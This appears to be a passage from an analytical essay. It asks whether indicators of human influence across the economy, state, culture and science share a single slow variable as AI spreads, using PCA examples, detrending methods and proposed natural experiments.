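Suppose four indicators of human influence, one each for the economy, the state, culture and science, have pairwise correlations of 0.8. The first principal component then accounts for (1 + 3 × 0.8)/4, or 85 percent, of their variance. This is a larger share than in the historical data, but it alone would not justify calling the component "human influence" and looking for slowing down in it.

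But the correlation could come entirely from a shared trend. If AI becomes cheaper every year, all four indicators may decline together even though none of them affects the others. Strong links between the domains could produce the same figures without any trend. With equal links and independent shocks, it would take a c of about 0.31:

| | Shared trend, no links | Links of 0.31, no trend |
|---|---|---|
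| Correlation between any two indicators | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Share of the first component | 85% | 85% |
| Share after removing the trend | 25% | 85% |
| Slowest and fastest recovery rates | 1 and 1 | 0.08 and 1.31 |
| Two time units after a 10-point loss in one domain | 1.4 points there, none elsewhere | 2.7 points there, 2.0 in each of the others |

The first component is an order parameter in the right-hand column, but in the left-hand column it is only a common factor (a pattern that several series share) and mostly reflects the price of AI. A recovery rate estimated from that factor would be a poor measure of how any domain responds to a disturbance.

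Removing the trend separates the two cases in this example, but real trends are rarely so simple. Hamilton, Ma and Xi (2022), in *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables*, discuss how drifting series can appear to share factors that do not exist. They propose forecasting each series from its own past and applying principal component analysis to the forecast errors. In their simulations, forecasting two years ahead worked well with 50 years of data, while forecasting one period ahead also worked with much shorter records. Only forecasting one period ahead is realistic for measures of AI use.

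Even this method would not distinguish links from shared shocks, such as the release of a new AI model.

### What would settle the question

As with linked sectors, the clearest evidence would come from shocks that hit only one domain. For example, a court might order a country's welfare agency to stop using AI for six months. Researchers could then check whether human influence in other domains changes and whether those domains take longer to recover from later disturbances.

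In the two-domain example, a loss of 10 points in the economy causes a loss in the state of at most 0.4 points when c is 0.1 and at most 4.0 points when c is 0.9. If the measure for the state typically fluctuates by 2 points and each event gives one independent reading, the larger effect is twice the standard error after a single event, while the smaller effect would take about 100 events to reach that level. Researchers could therefore detect fairly quickly any links strong enough to create a single variable, but links of 0.1 might go undetected for decades.

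The timing of recovery would provide a second check. If the domains share one slow variable, the remaining losses in all of them should eventually fade at the same slow rate, wherever the shock began. Different rates would mean the domains do not share one. Links between domains may strengthen as companies and governments come to rely on the same few AI systems, so researchers would need to repeat these tests every few years.

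Researchers could also compare places that have the same total loss in different domains. Suppose one country has lost 8 points of influence in the economy and another has lost 8 points in the state. With c at 0.9, both countries are down 3.2 to 3.4 points in each domain after two units of time, so the total is enough to predict the outcome. With c at 0.1, the first country is still down 1.1 points in the economy and 0.2 in the state, and the second has the reverse, but a single index would give both the same score throughout.
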